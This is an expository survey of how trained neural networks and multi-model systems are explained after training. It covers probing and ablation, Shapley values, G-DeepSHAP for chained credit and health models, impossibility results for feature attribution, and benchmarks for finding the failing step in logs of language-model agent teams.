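# Explaining Trained Neural Networks by Relating Their Components and Estimating What Opaque Components Compute

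## What it means to explain a system through its parts

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the program does well on examples. Engineers write the training procedure and the general layout of the network, but not the steps by which the finished network recognises a face or completes a sentence, and they mostly do not know what those steps are. A post-hoc explanation is an account of those steps, worked out after training, for a system that was not designed to be explained. One way to build one is to treat the system as a set of parts, find out how the parts affect one another, and estimate what each one computes.

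In mathematical notation a network is a composition of functions:

f = h_k ∘ … ∘ h_1

The function h_1 acts on the input, h_2 acts on the result of h_1, and so on until h_k gives the output. Each function is a layer. In a simple design, a layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products, and replaces any negative total with zero. The resulting numbers are the network's activations, and the unit that produces one of them is a neuron. Someone who has all the weights in h_7 could check every multiplication and still not know whether h_7 detects edges or stores names. Such a component is a black box. So is a component that a company keeps on its own servers, where outsiders can only send inputs and read outputs.

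The notation also covers systems larger than one network. In a composed system, some components take the outputs of others as inputs. For example, h_1 might convert speech to text, and h_2 might be a language model that responds to the text. Many such systems branch and rejoin, so a directed graph describes them better than a chain.

### Choosing the parts

A component is any part that an investigator treats as a unit. In a neural network, the obvious components are neurons, layers, filters (small pattern detectors that an image network slides across a picture) and attention heads (units that move information between word positions in a language model). Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on reverse-engineering networks, that single neurons and attention heads tend to respond to several unrelated things.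 Whole layers seem too coarse, and some representations may spread over several layers. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) likewise find in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that obvious structural parts often don't match functional roles. Researchers therefore also use components computed from the network's activations, such as directions along which many neurons vary together, though different procedures give different directions.

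The choice of component is thus a guess about how the system works. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend checking whether the wider population carries the same information without a neuron that responds to some category, and whether a handful of neurons would be enough when a pattern across thousands seems to matter. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers could still read task variables from the population after excluding every individually selective neuron. But single units are sometimes the right choice, since experimenters have changed an image network's behaviour by manipulating individual units that respond to recognisable objects.

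### Two questions

An investigator can ask how a system's components relate to one another and what function a particular component computes. Answering one question may leave the other unanswered. In the system f = h_2 ∘ h_1, an investigator may know that h_2 depends heavily on a certain output of h_1 without knowing what that output represents. Even an exact formula for the output would not show whether h_2 uses it.

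Richard Mallah made a related distinction in the Future of Life Institute's January 2017 survey, *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research*. He lists the transparency of "whiteboxes", systems open to introspection, separately from the interpretability of "blackboxes", and calls the two "qualitatively different". For black boxes, he lists methods that work from outside, such as varying the inputs or fitting a simple model to the system's decisions near one case. He puts visualising what a neural network has learned under white boxes. That makes sense for someone who has the weights, but the same network is a black box to a user who does not, and parts of it may remain one even to its makers.

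Philosophers of science had already studied this kind of explanation, mainly in biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition, in which a mechanism consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for some phenomenon. The entry contrasts organisation with mere aggregation, in which a property of the whole is a simple sum over the parts, as with the weight of a heap. A clock's timekeeping depends on organisation, because it depends on which wheel drives which.

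In *Explanation*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen describe how life scientists explain a phenomenon by presenting a model of the mechanism behind it, often with diagrams and simulations. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) applies this strategy to neural networks. The investigator decomposes the system into parts and operations, localises each operation in a part, and may then recompose the findings into a working model of the whole. Sharkey and colleagues describe a similar sequence for networks, ending with validation.

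Explaining a system through its parts assumes that its functions are located in particular parts, and that assumption can fail. Silberstein and Chemero (2013), in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that systems neuroscience contains good explanations in which neither localisation nor decomposition works. Localisation and decomposition may also fail for trained networks.

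### Observing and intervening

The easiest evidence to gather comes from observing a system as it runs. An investigator records activations on many inputs and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from those activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but the network may not use it. Hu and colleagues cite a study of human vision in which an object's category could be read from much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object.

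A probe can read information from a network even when training did not put it there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a test in which probes used each layer of the language model BERT to predict whether a film review was positive or negative. At every layer, they beat random guessing by a wide margin. The researchers then trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes on the trained model did not do significantly better than these at any layer, though their advantage grew in the later layers. Comparing the probes only with random guessing had therefore failed to separate what the network computes from what was already present in the words of the review.

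An intervention is a deliberate change to one component, made to see what else changes. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by fixing its output at zero or at its average value. Patching replaces the component's activity with its activity on a different input. If the network's output changes, the component is causally relevant to that output, which a probe cannot establish.

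The effect of an ablation depends on how the rest of the system responds. Later components keep their weights but receive altered inputs, and in language models they sometimes compensate for part of the missing contribution, which is called self-repair. Hu and colleagues compare this with experiments on zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one song region stopped the birds from singing normally, but birds with permanent damage there recovered. The sudden silencing had disrupted downstream circuits, so its effect exaggerated the region's own contribution. Ablation can therefore understate or overstate what a component contributes, and even a large effect does not show what operation the component performs.

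### Attribution scores and surrogates

An attribution score measures how much something contributed to an output. Three research communities developed such scores separately, one for input features, one for training examples, and one for internal components. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that the three kinds of attribution mostly share techniques and differ in what they attribute the output to.

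| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Internal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Cover part of an image and rerun the model | Leave out an example and retrain | Ablate or patch a component and rerun |
| Gradients | Calculate the output's sensitivity to each feature | Estimate the effect of retraining from gradients of the loss | Multiply a component's gradient by the difference between two activations |
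| Linear approximation | Fit a linear model to outputs with various features missing | Fit one to outputs after training on various subsets | Fit one to outputs under various ablations |

Perturbation measures an effect directly but requires a new run, or retraining, for each item. Gradients cover all the items in a few passes, but they describe small changes and may be inaccurate for complete removal. A linear approximation takes many runs to fit, then predicts the effect of removing a group by adding up its members' scores. It therefore treats the system as an aggregate, and experiments are needed to test whether a given network is close enough to one.

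A fitted linear model of this sort is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates a more complex one. Zhang and colleagues report that eight well-known methods for scoring input features all amount to fitting a linear surrogate around one input. The methods differ in which nearby inputs they sample and how they measure error, which helps explain why they can disagree about the same prediction.

A surrogate is useful as an explanation only so far as it is faithful, meaning that it matches what the system computes and does not merely sound plausible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a quantity:

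L(e) = E_{q∼μ} [ D(q(f), S_e(q)) ]

Here q is a question about the network f, such as what it would output if component 5 were set to zero. The true answer is q(f), the answer from explanation e is S_e(q), and D measures the gap between them. L(e) is the average gap over a distribution μ of questions, so a low value means a faithful explanation. The choice of μ matters because a surrogate can reproduce every output on ordinary inputs and still predict the wrong result for every intervention.

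### The Shapley value and a redundant pair

Ablating one component at a time gives a poor picture of components that work together or stand in for each other. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide the winnings of a game among its players, takes every combination into account. Let N be a set of n components, and let v(S) be the system's performance with the components in S intact and all others ablated. The Shapley value of component i is

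φ_i = (1/n) · Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

where C(n−1, |S|) is the number of subsets of size |S| that leave out i. The formula takes the difference that i makes to each subset, averages over subsets of equal size, and then averages over the n possible sizes. The same number results from adding the components in random order, noting the change when i arrives, and averaging over all orders. No other rule has all of these properties: a component that never changes anything gets zero, interchangeable components get equal scores, scores for separate performance measures add up, and the scores together come to v(N) − v(∅).

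Suppose a system has two components, A and B, and either is enough to produce the output. Then v(∅) = 0 and v(A) = v(B) = v(AB) = 1. Removing A alone changes nothing, because v(AB) − v(B) = 0, and the same goes for B. An investigator who ablated them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. The Shapley value of A is

φ_A = ½ · [(v(A) − v(∅)) + (v(AB) − v(B))] = ½ · [1 + 0] = ½

and by symmetry B also gets ½. The score has found the contribution that single ablations missed. It has not found the organisation, however. If the system needed both components, so that v(A) = v(B) = 0 and v(AB) = 1, each would again score ½. Single ablations separate the two systems at once, since removing either component would now destroy the output.

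Real networks have too many combinations of components to calculate Shapley values exactly, so Ghorbani and Zou estimated them by sampling in *Neuron Shapley* (2020). They scored the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, and removed filters by fixing each one's output at its average. Removing the 10 highest-scoring filters cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. The scores identified filters the classifier depends on, but not what those filters detect.

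The redundant pair also makes it hard to identify the right circuit. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that supposedly produces a behaviour, and the usual check of its faithfulness is to ablate everything outside it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which A and B each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all pass the check perfectly, and preferring the smallest circuit leaves {A} and {B} tied. Interventions can distinguish the three. If A is set to 1 while the input is 0, the real system outputs 1 but the circuit {B} predicts 0, so {B} is ruled out. Setting B to 1 instead rules out {A} in the same way, which leaves only {A, B}.

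Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, discuss a criterion called completeness that leads to the same conclusion. It requires that removing any group of the circuit's components affect the circuit and the full model alike. The circuit {A} fails this requirement because removing A leaves nothing in the circuit, while the full model still works using B. They also note that faithfulness, completeness and minimality are in tension, and that a circuit cannot always satisfy all three.

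### Testing an explanation

We can test any explanation of a system through its parts, whether those parts are neurons or whole models, by checking whether it predicts the effect of a new intervention, whether it predicts behaviour on new inputs, and whether a rival explanation would do as well.

An intervention counts as new if it wasn't used to build the explanation. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state the operation that a component supposedly performs, then derive from it which later quantities should change, how they should change, and which should stay the same. Such a specific prediction is easier to prove wrong than a vague one like "something will get worse", which rarely fails.

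Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanism to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Testing predictions on new inputs matters because explanations that give the same predictions for all the data so far can give different ones for the next input.

Rival explanations of the same network are easy to find. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They searched it exhaustively and found many different circuits that did the task perfectly, each with several valid interpretations. Statisticians call an explanation identifiable when the evidence singles it out, and by the usual criteria no explanation of this network was identifiable.

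Findings for larger networks conflict. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion weights and found circuits that differed in structure but were interchangeable in function. If this held generally, the only uncertainty would be where a computation happens. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the analysis in ways that a careful researcher could defend, and the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. In that situation, two competent teams could study the same behaviour and report mechanisms that do different things.

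## Credit and medical predictions made by several models in series

When someone applies for a loan, the bank's model may take a credit score as an input, and that score is often the output of another company's model. A rejected applicant might learn from an explanation of the bank's model alone that their credit score was too low, but not what lowered it. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) describes G-DeepSHAP, a method that traces such a prediction back to the original inputs. The components here are whole models, and no single institution needs to have all of them.

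### Passing shares back through a chain

G-DeepSHAP explains one case at a time by comparing it with a baseline, which is a second case, such as another loan applicant. The final outputs for the two cases differ by some amount, and the method divides that amount among the inputs. It starts at the end of the chain:

1. Run both cases through the chain and record every intermediate output.
2. Divide the difference in the final output among the last model's inputs.
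3. If an earlier model produced one of those inputs, divide that input's share among the earlier model's own inputs, in proportion to what each contributed to the change in the intermediate output.
4. Continue until only the original inputs hold shares.

Each division uses Shapley values, which the method calculates exactly for linear models and decision trees and approximates for neural networks.

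In symbols, let h_1, …, h_k be the models, f_i = h_i ∘ … ∘ h_1 the chain up to model i, x the case and b the baseline. Then

ψ^k = φ(h_k)

ψ^i = φ(h_i) · [ψ^(i+1) ÷ (f_i(x) − f_i(b))], for i = k−1, …, 1

Here ψ^i lists the share of the final output credited to each input of model i. The table φ(h_i) has a row for each input of model i and a column for each output. Each entry is the input's contribution to the change in that output. The bracket gives the credit per unit of change in each intermediate output, or zero if that output did not change. Chen and colleagues call this the generalized rescale rule, because it extends a rule from DeepLIFT, an earlier method for the layers of a single network.

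The entries in each column of φ(h_i) add up to the difference that the rule divides by, so the shares at every stage add up to f_k(x) − f_k(b). This property is called completeness or efficiency. In their preprint, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) also prove that the shares equal the exact Shapley values if every model in the chain is linear.

### A correct total with the wrong shares

The rule is only an approximation for nonlinear models. Suppose the first model calculates s = x1 + x2 and the second outputs max(s − 2, 0). The baseline is (0, 0) and the case is (3, 2), so s rises from 0 to 5 and the output rises from 0 to 3. Since s is the second model's only input, the rule attributes the whole increase of 3 to s. This is 3/5 = 0.6 per unit of s, so x1 receives 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 and x2 receives 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

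The exact Shapley values also depend on what happens when only one input changes:

| Inputs changed from the baseline | s | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 3 | 1 |
| x2 only | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 5 | 3 |

If x1 changes first, it adds 1, and x2 then adds 2. If x2 changes first, it adds nothing, and x1 then adds 3. Averaging over the two orders gives x1 a value of 2 and x2 a value of 1.

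Both pairs of shares add up to 3, so a correct total does not show that the shares are right. The rule uses only the first and last rows of the table and in effect treats the second model as a straight line between them. The exact calculation also uses the middle rows, where the threshold at 2 affects the result.

The error can be worse when inputs have opposite effects. Let s = x1 − x2, let the output be max(s, 0), and let both inputs rise from 0 to 2. Because s stays at 0, the rule assigns both inputs a value of zero, although their exact values are 1 and −1.

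The shares also depend on where one model ends and the next begins. A single model that calculated max(x1 + x2 − 2, 0) could receive the exact shares of 2 and 1, even though its outputs would be identical to the two-model chain's. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may explain models that compute the same function differently.

In *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) discuss a finer rule that can reduce the error. It separates the inputs that raise s from those that lower it, and calculates Shapley values for the two groups. It would not help in the first example, where both inputs raise s. They also tried a modified grouping on the function max(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + 100, 0), and it came much closer to the exact values than the rescale rule did. Using more groups makes the calculation more accurate, but the amount of computation grows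 exponentially with the number of groups.

### What each institution must reveal

If the models belong to different institutions, the bank first explains its model in terms of the bank's data and the scores it bought. It then sends each score's share to the company that supplied the score, which divides that share among its own inputs and sends back the result. In the example above, the second model's owner would send the number 3. The first model's owner, knowing that s rose by 5, would reply with 1.8 and 1.2. Neither owner would have to disclose its model's formula.

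The bank would still have to reveal how much each score affected a particular decision, and the scoring company would have to reveal which inputs it uses and how much each one counted. All the institutions must use the same baseline cases, so they need data on the same people. If there are many baselines, they have to repeat the calculation for each one, because the change in the score differs. Over many applicants, the information they exchange could reveal a good deal about how a private model behaves.

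### Tests on loans, health records and genes

Chen and colleagues simulated the loan chain with data on homeowners who had applied for a line of credit. They gave three features to a "fraud" model and nine to a "credit" model, then fed both scores and the remaining features to a "bank" model. All three models learned to predict repayment, so the fraud score did not really measure fraud. The bank model predicted repayment only modestly well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.681 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

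Explaining only the bank model made the two scores look extremely important. Passing the shares back showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account. The credit score relied on the number of months since the last missed payment, and a low number counted in the applicant's favour, the opposite of what a loan officer would expect. The model may have learned something odd, or the data may use a low number for people who never missed a payment, but the shares cannot show which is true.

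For the health test, they trained a model to predict deaths using US survey data from 1999 to 2008, and tested it on data from 2009 to 2014. They treated the model's error formula as one more model at the end of the chain, so that the shares explained the error rather than the prediction. They then planted a fault by recording some people's weight in pounds instead of kilograms. Among people who died, the shares showed that weight caused many of the errors. Among survivors, the fault was not clearly visible, because the model treated higher weight as protective and the fault therefore made it more confident in a correct prediction.

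The comparison methods were KernelSHAP and IME, which estimate Shapley values by running the chain on many altered inputs, and LIME, which fits a linear approximation of the chain near the case being explained. In each comparison, the researchers took the features with the largest shares, replaced their values with averages, and measured how much the output or the error changed. The published text gives the differences in speed as orders of magnitude.

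| Chain | Result of removing top features | Speed of G-DeepSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Two scores, then a bank model | Close to the best method, much better than LIME | Several orders of magnitude faster than KernelSHAP and IME, one order faster than LIME |
| Mortality model, then its error | Close to the best for features that raised the error, best for those that lowered it | Two orders of magnitude faster than all three |
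| Image network, then decision trees, to recognise handwritten zeros | Better than KernelSHAP and LIME, similar to IME | One order of magnitude faster than all three |

These tests depend only on the order of the features. In the worked example, shares of 1.8 and 1.2 put x1 first, as do the exact shares of 2 and 1, so removing features in order would give the same result for both. The comparisons therefore support G-DeepSHAP as a fast way to rank features, but they are weak evidence that the sizes of the shares are right.

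The biological test did not compare the method with a rival or report run times. Two models predicted Alzheimer's disease and the stage of breast tumours from gene activity, with areas under the curve of 0.959 and 0.932. The researchers added up the shares of individual genes to score biological pathways, then looked for earlier studies that linked the top genes and pathways to the disease. They found several, including one on a gene that correlates with breast tumour size. But such a search can find support for many genes, and the researchers did not report a similar search for low-ranked ones. Chen and colleagues also call the two models neural networks in the published text but boosted decision trees in the preprint's appendix.

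Chen and colleagues recommend the method for debugging and finding ideas to investigate. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest running an exact method to completion or using a model that people can interpret directly. They add that neither may be feasible for credit scores, where separate companies own the models.

### Choosing the baseline

Each input's share depends on the baseline. In the worked example, changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (2, 0) leaves the total at 3, but the exact shares become 1 for x1 and 2 for x2, so x2 now matters more. The rescale rule is exact in this case because s never falls below the threshold.

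Chen and colleagues show the same effect with a model that predicts death within 15 years. When they compared a 74-year-old man with the general population, his prediction depended mostly on his age and gender. When they compared him with other older men, his gender had no effect, his age mattered less and his physical activity mattered much more. Both explanations can be correct because they compare him with different groups.

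A feature that has the same value in the case and the baseline gets no share, so an all-black baseline image gives no credit to black pixels, even in a picture of a black horse. Chen and colleagues avoid this by averaging the shares over many baselines, such as 1,000 random training images. Using a single averaged image as the baseline would not be equivalent, because the output for an average input is generally not the average of the outputs.

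Mixing values from two cases can also create inputs that could never occur. *RelShap* (2026) gives the example of a table with columns for age and life stage. Changing the age but not the life stage can test the model on an impossible person. The method in *RelShap* forces such columns to change together, but users must know the rules that link them. People who explain a pipeline often receive only the final table and can't see how earlier steps produced it.

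An alternative is to average over cases that resemble the one being explained on the features held fixed. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this generally gives different Shapley values from mixing, unless the features are independent. It can also credit a feature that the model never uses because that feature correlates with one it does use. Chen and colleagues chose mixing partly for that reason.

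### What attributions cannot reveal

Even exact Shapley values may not answer a user's question. An applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and a doctor may want to know whether a diagnosis depends on a watermark in an X-ray. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at questions like these.

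The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each input, every input gets the share it would get from its own function alone. Shapley values meet both requirements, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to each input along a path from the baseline to the case.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the input must be able to vary continuously around the case, and some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood in question. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Moderately sized neural networks are usually rich enough.

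Suppose a user wants to tell two local behaviours apart, such as rising and falling, and has only the attribution to go on. Call one behaviour the null hypothesis. Specificity is the probability of accepting the null when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the other behaviour is true, each taken for the worst model in the class. The theorem states that, for every possible decision rule,

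specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip already achieves equality, with both at 0.5.

Two models with one input each show why. The baseline is x = 0 and the case is x = 1. The first model outputs x, and the second outputs 3x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − x after that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the case, so any complete method must give the input a share of 1 in both models. Yet near the case, increasing the input raises the first output and lowers the second. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a model of this kind exists for every combination of attribution and local behaviour.

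This is a worst-case result, and networks trained in practice might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether explanation methods could be used to predict which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to chance.

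G-DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values, so calculating them exactly would not avoid the theorem. The way around it is to ask the model directly. To learn whether an output changes with a feature, a user can vary the feature and look. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the input, then n random trials within a distance δ detect a change of size ε with

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

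and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials are enough for a sensitivity above 90% with one feature. For ten features together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at roughly 20,000, because the cost grows exponentially.

Direct queries could also work across institutions, since a scoring company could return scores for altered inputs without handing over its model. But it would have to answer a great many queries, and the answers would reveal more about the model than a few shares would.

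Later work has looked for conditions under which attributions are useful. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might classify other cases, beyond what the prediction already reveals. By this definition, Shapley values are informative for sufficiently shallow decision trees but not for trees of unlimited depth. Gradients are informative for differentiable functions with small slope and curvature, but not for differentiable functions in general. An attribution is therefore useful when the model is guaranteed to be simple. The bank model in the loan test combined 100 trees, each at most three levels deep. Together they can behave like one much deeper tree, so the result for shallow trees does not necessarily apply to the bank model.

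### When explanations disagree

Different attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5. They trace much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline and the meaning of a "missing" feature. They also cite the impossibility theorem as evidence that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, but this overstates the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients, which are not complete, can reliably detect sensitivity to sufficiently small changes.

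A single method can also give different explanations for equally accurate models. *Signal or noise?* reports a correlation of only 0.52 between attribution maps for heart-signal classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Each map may still be faithful to its network, since the networks may use different parts of the signal. But a cardiologist could not safely treat any one map as a discovery about the heart.

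*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that some of this instability is unavoidable. If two features carry nearly the same information, one accurate model may rely more on the first and another on the second. A ranking that orders the two features faithfully for each model has to change between models, so it cannot be stable. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two features unranked.

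Agreement among several models can show which explanations are likely to hold up. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) measured how much four models agreed about each case, then checked whether a fifth agreed with them. The fifth model agreed 89.2% of the time when the agreement score was above 0.7, but only 34.1% of the time, barely above chance, when the score was below 0.5. This check requires several trained models, which a bank that buys a single credit score does not have.

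Another problem with a chain of models is determining how much each one contributed to a bad forecast. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites*, study banks' forecasts of loan losses, which multiply the outputs of several models. They illustrate the problem with a sales forecast. The predicted price is $2 and the predicted volume 16, but the actual figures are $1 and 10, so forecast sales of $32 exceed actual sales of $10 by $22. Correcting the price first assigns $16 of the error to price and $6 to volume. Correcting the volume first assigns $10 to price and $12 to volume. The Shapley value averages the results of the two orders, assigning $13 to price and $9 to volume.

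A bank with three component models needs only eight combinations, so it can calculate these values exactly. It also needs to know what each component should have predicted, which isn't always possible. For example, a bank learns how much money a default costs only when a borrower defaults. For all other loans, Mei and Lin assume that the model estimated that cost correctly, so they assign it no blame for errors on those loans.

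The outputs of separate models may not determine a single answer. Hong and Fan (2024), in *Reconciling Explanations in Multi-Model Systems through Probabilistic Argumentation*, consider a system for diagnosing brain disease. One model gives a 0.7 probability of an abnormality in the brain scan, and another gives a 0.6 probability of a cognitive abnormality. A third gives a 0.6 probability of Alzheimer's disease if the scan is abnormal, and 0.5 if the patient has a cognitive abnormality. None of the models gives the probability that a patient has Alzheimer's disease together with both abnormalities, or with neither. Depending on those two probabilities, the overall probability of Alzheimer's disease could be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.70.

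Hong and Fan let the user choose the highest value, the lowest, or the one that adds the fewest assumptions about the missing information. Each choice yields a single consistent account, but all three accounts fit the models' outputs equally well. Data on how often patients have the disease with both abnormalities, or with neither, could narrow the range.

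## Finding the step that made a team of language-model agents fail

Teams of language-model agents are harder to follow than the models in a loan chain, which run in a fixed order and pass numbers to one another. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as searching the web or editing a file, sees the result and chooses the next action, often dozens of times. In a team, agents with different jobs exchange messages, and one of them, the orchestrator, may decide during the run which agent acts next. G-DeepSHAP's method of passing shares back through a chain does not work for these teams, because the order of work can change from run to run and text messages cannot be divided into shares.

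When a team of agents fails, its developers usually have a log of every step. Failure attribution means identifying the component responsible and the step where it went wrong, called the decisive step. The component is usually an agent, but in a system with only one agent it can be a part such as the planner. Reading long logs is slow, so researchers mostly use another language model, called the judge, to do this.

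### Which mistake was decisive

The step that made a team fail may come after the first visible mistake. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in which an agent states an invented fact at step 10, and a verifier, an agent whose job is to catch such errors, lets it through at step 12. They attribute the failure to the verifier at step 12 because the team could still have recovered at step 11.

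Formally, they define the decisive step as

t* = min { t : every feasible continuation after step t fails }

and hold responsible whichever component acted at t*. Taken literally, this is very strict. The verifier's lapse does not make failure inevitable if some later agent might happen to notice the error. Their rule therefore also takes roles into account: an error counts as recoverable for as long as a component with the explicit job of correcting it has yet to act. To apply the rule, a judge has to know what each agent's job was as well as what it did.

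Who&When, the 2025 benchmark on which later work in this area is modeled, instead defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction alone would have turned failure into success. In the example, correcting the invented fact at step 10 would have been enough, so the first agent is at fault under this definition, while the verifier is at fault under Chen, Wang and colleagues' definition. Both definitions are reasonable, but a judge that follows one will score lower on a test that uses the other.

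### Comparing diagnoses with labels

The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The benchmark's creators reported headline accuracies of 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. Naming the agent is easier partly because a run has many more steps than agents. Step accuracy has since risen. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) lists best published figures of 52% for teams assembled by an algorithm and 28% for teams designed by people.

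Some of the difficulty came from missing information. The Who&When logs record what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it had received. Chen, Wang and colleagues estimate that for at least 21% of the 184 failures, a developer could not reliably find the cause from outputs alone. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, supplies the inputs too, along with a description of the system and a copy that researchers can run. It holds 220 failures from three systems: Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task, Magentic-One, which has a fixed team under an orchestrator, and SWE-Agent, a single agent that edits software. They gave a judge that could browse the logs more or less of this information:

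| What the judge could see | Agent correct | Step correct |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Everything except the description of the task and system | 57% | 23% |
| Everything except the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Only the agents' outputs | 54% | 17% |

Chen, Wang and colleagues report that full information gave relative gains of 22% in agent accuracy and 76% in step accuracy. Both accuracies rose by about 12 or 13 percentage points.

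They also let the judge use the running copy. The judge proposed candidate steps, reran the system from those points with changes, and revised its answer. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, which means the judge found the right step in about seven more of the 220 failures. Agent accuracy hardly changed.

Early mistakes were particularly hard to find in Magentic-One. The judge found the decisive step only 8% of the time when it came in the first third of a run, compared with 52% when it came in the last third. A bad plan may cause no visible trouble until much later, when the log contains many other steps that could be to blame. People find the task difficult too. Before the annotators discussed their disagreements, their agreement on the step was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some of a judge's "errors" may be defensible readings of the log.

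*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids this problem by creating failures deliberately. Its pipeline replays a successful run exactly up to some step, injects an error there and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark, the pipeline keeps a run only if the error turns success into failure. The benchmark contains 12,326 failed runs with known faulty steps, covering 18 kinds of error in 15 agent frameworks, across text, images and video. These labels have better causal support than an annotator's opinion, although an agent that behaves randomly may fail after an injected error for an unrelated reason.

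### High scores without a diagnosis

A judge can match the labeled failure step without understanding the run. Naagarajan and Streif tested a rule that names the last step of every run without reading any of it. On three sets of failures by agents that served simulated airline or retail customers, the rule matched the label 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. It beat every other method they tested on those sets, including a judge built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

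The last-step rule worked because of how the failures were labelled. Most of the agents had given up and handed the customer to a human without doing anything irreversible. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures to look for an action that had put the goal out of reach, and found one in 66 (11%). For the rest, they followed a convention and labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is normally near the end. On the failures with a verified decisive step, the rule's accuracy fell to near chance.

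The range of 67% to 96% comes from Naagarajan and Streif's own collection, though later work has cited it as a finding about existing benchmarks. On another of their sets, where agents more often took harmful actions, choosing the last step was correct only 15% of the time. On the two parts of Who&When, choosing the best fixed position scored 12% and 16%, so published methods that reach 28% and 52% must be using some of the runs' content.

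The convention also made one judge look worse than it was. When the researchers told a judge built on the model Mistral-Small-24B that giving up counted as the decisive step, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another. Much of its apparent failure had been a disagreement about the word "decisive". For future tests, they recommend reporting the lift:

L = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best fixed-position rule

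A method that is right 53% of the time where the last-step rule is right 88% of the time has a lift of −0.35.

Injected errors leave other clues. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on two of the systems in Who&When Pro. It scored each step separately, so it could not compare a claim with anything earlier in the run. It still found the faulty step in all 311 runs of one system, ALFAgent, and in 95% of 3,276 runs of another. GPT-4.1, which could read whole runs, found the faulty step in 58.8% of ALFAgent runs.

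ALFAgent had another flaw. Runs resumed after the injected error no longer included the agent's reasoning, so picking the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Judges that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least as well. But when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 points, while those of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which weren't trained on the labels, fell by at most 9. The trained judges had mostly learned to find where the recorded reasoning stopped, and a developer choosing a judge by its original score would have picked one of them.

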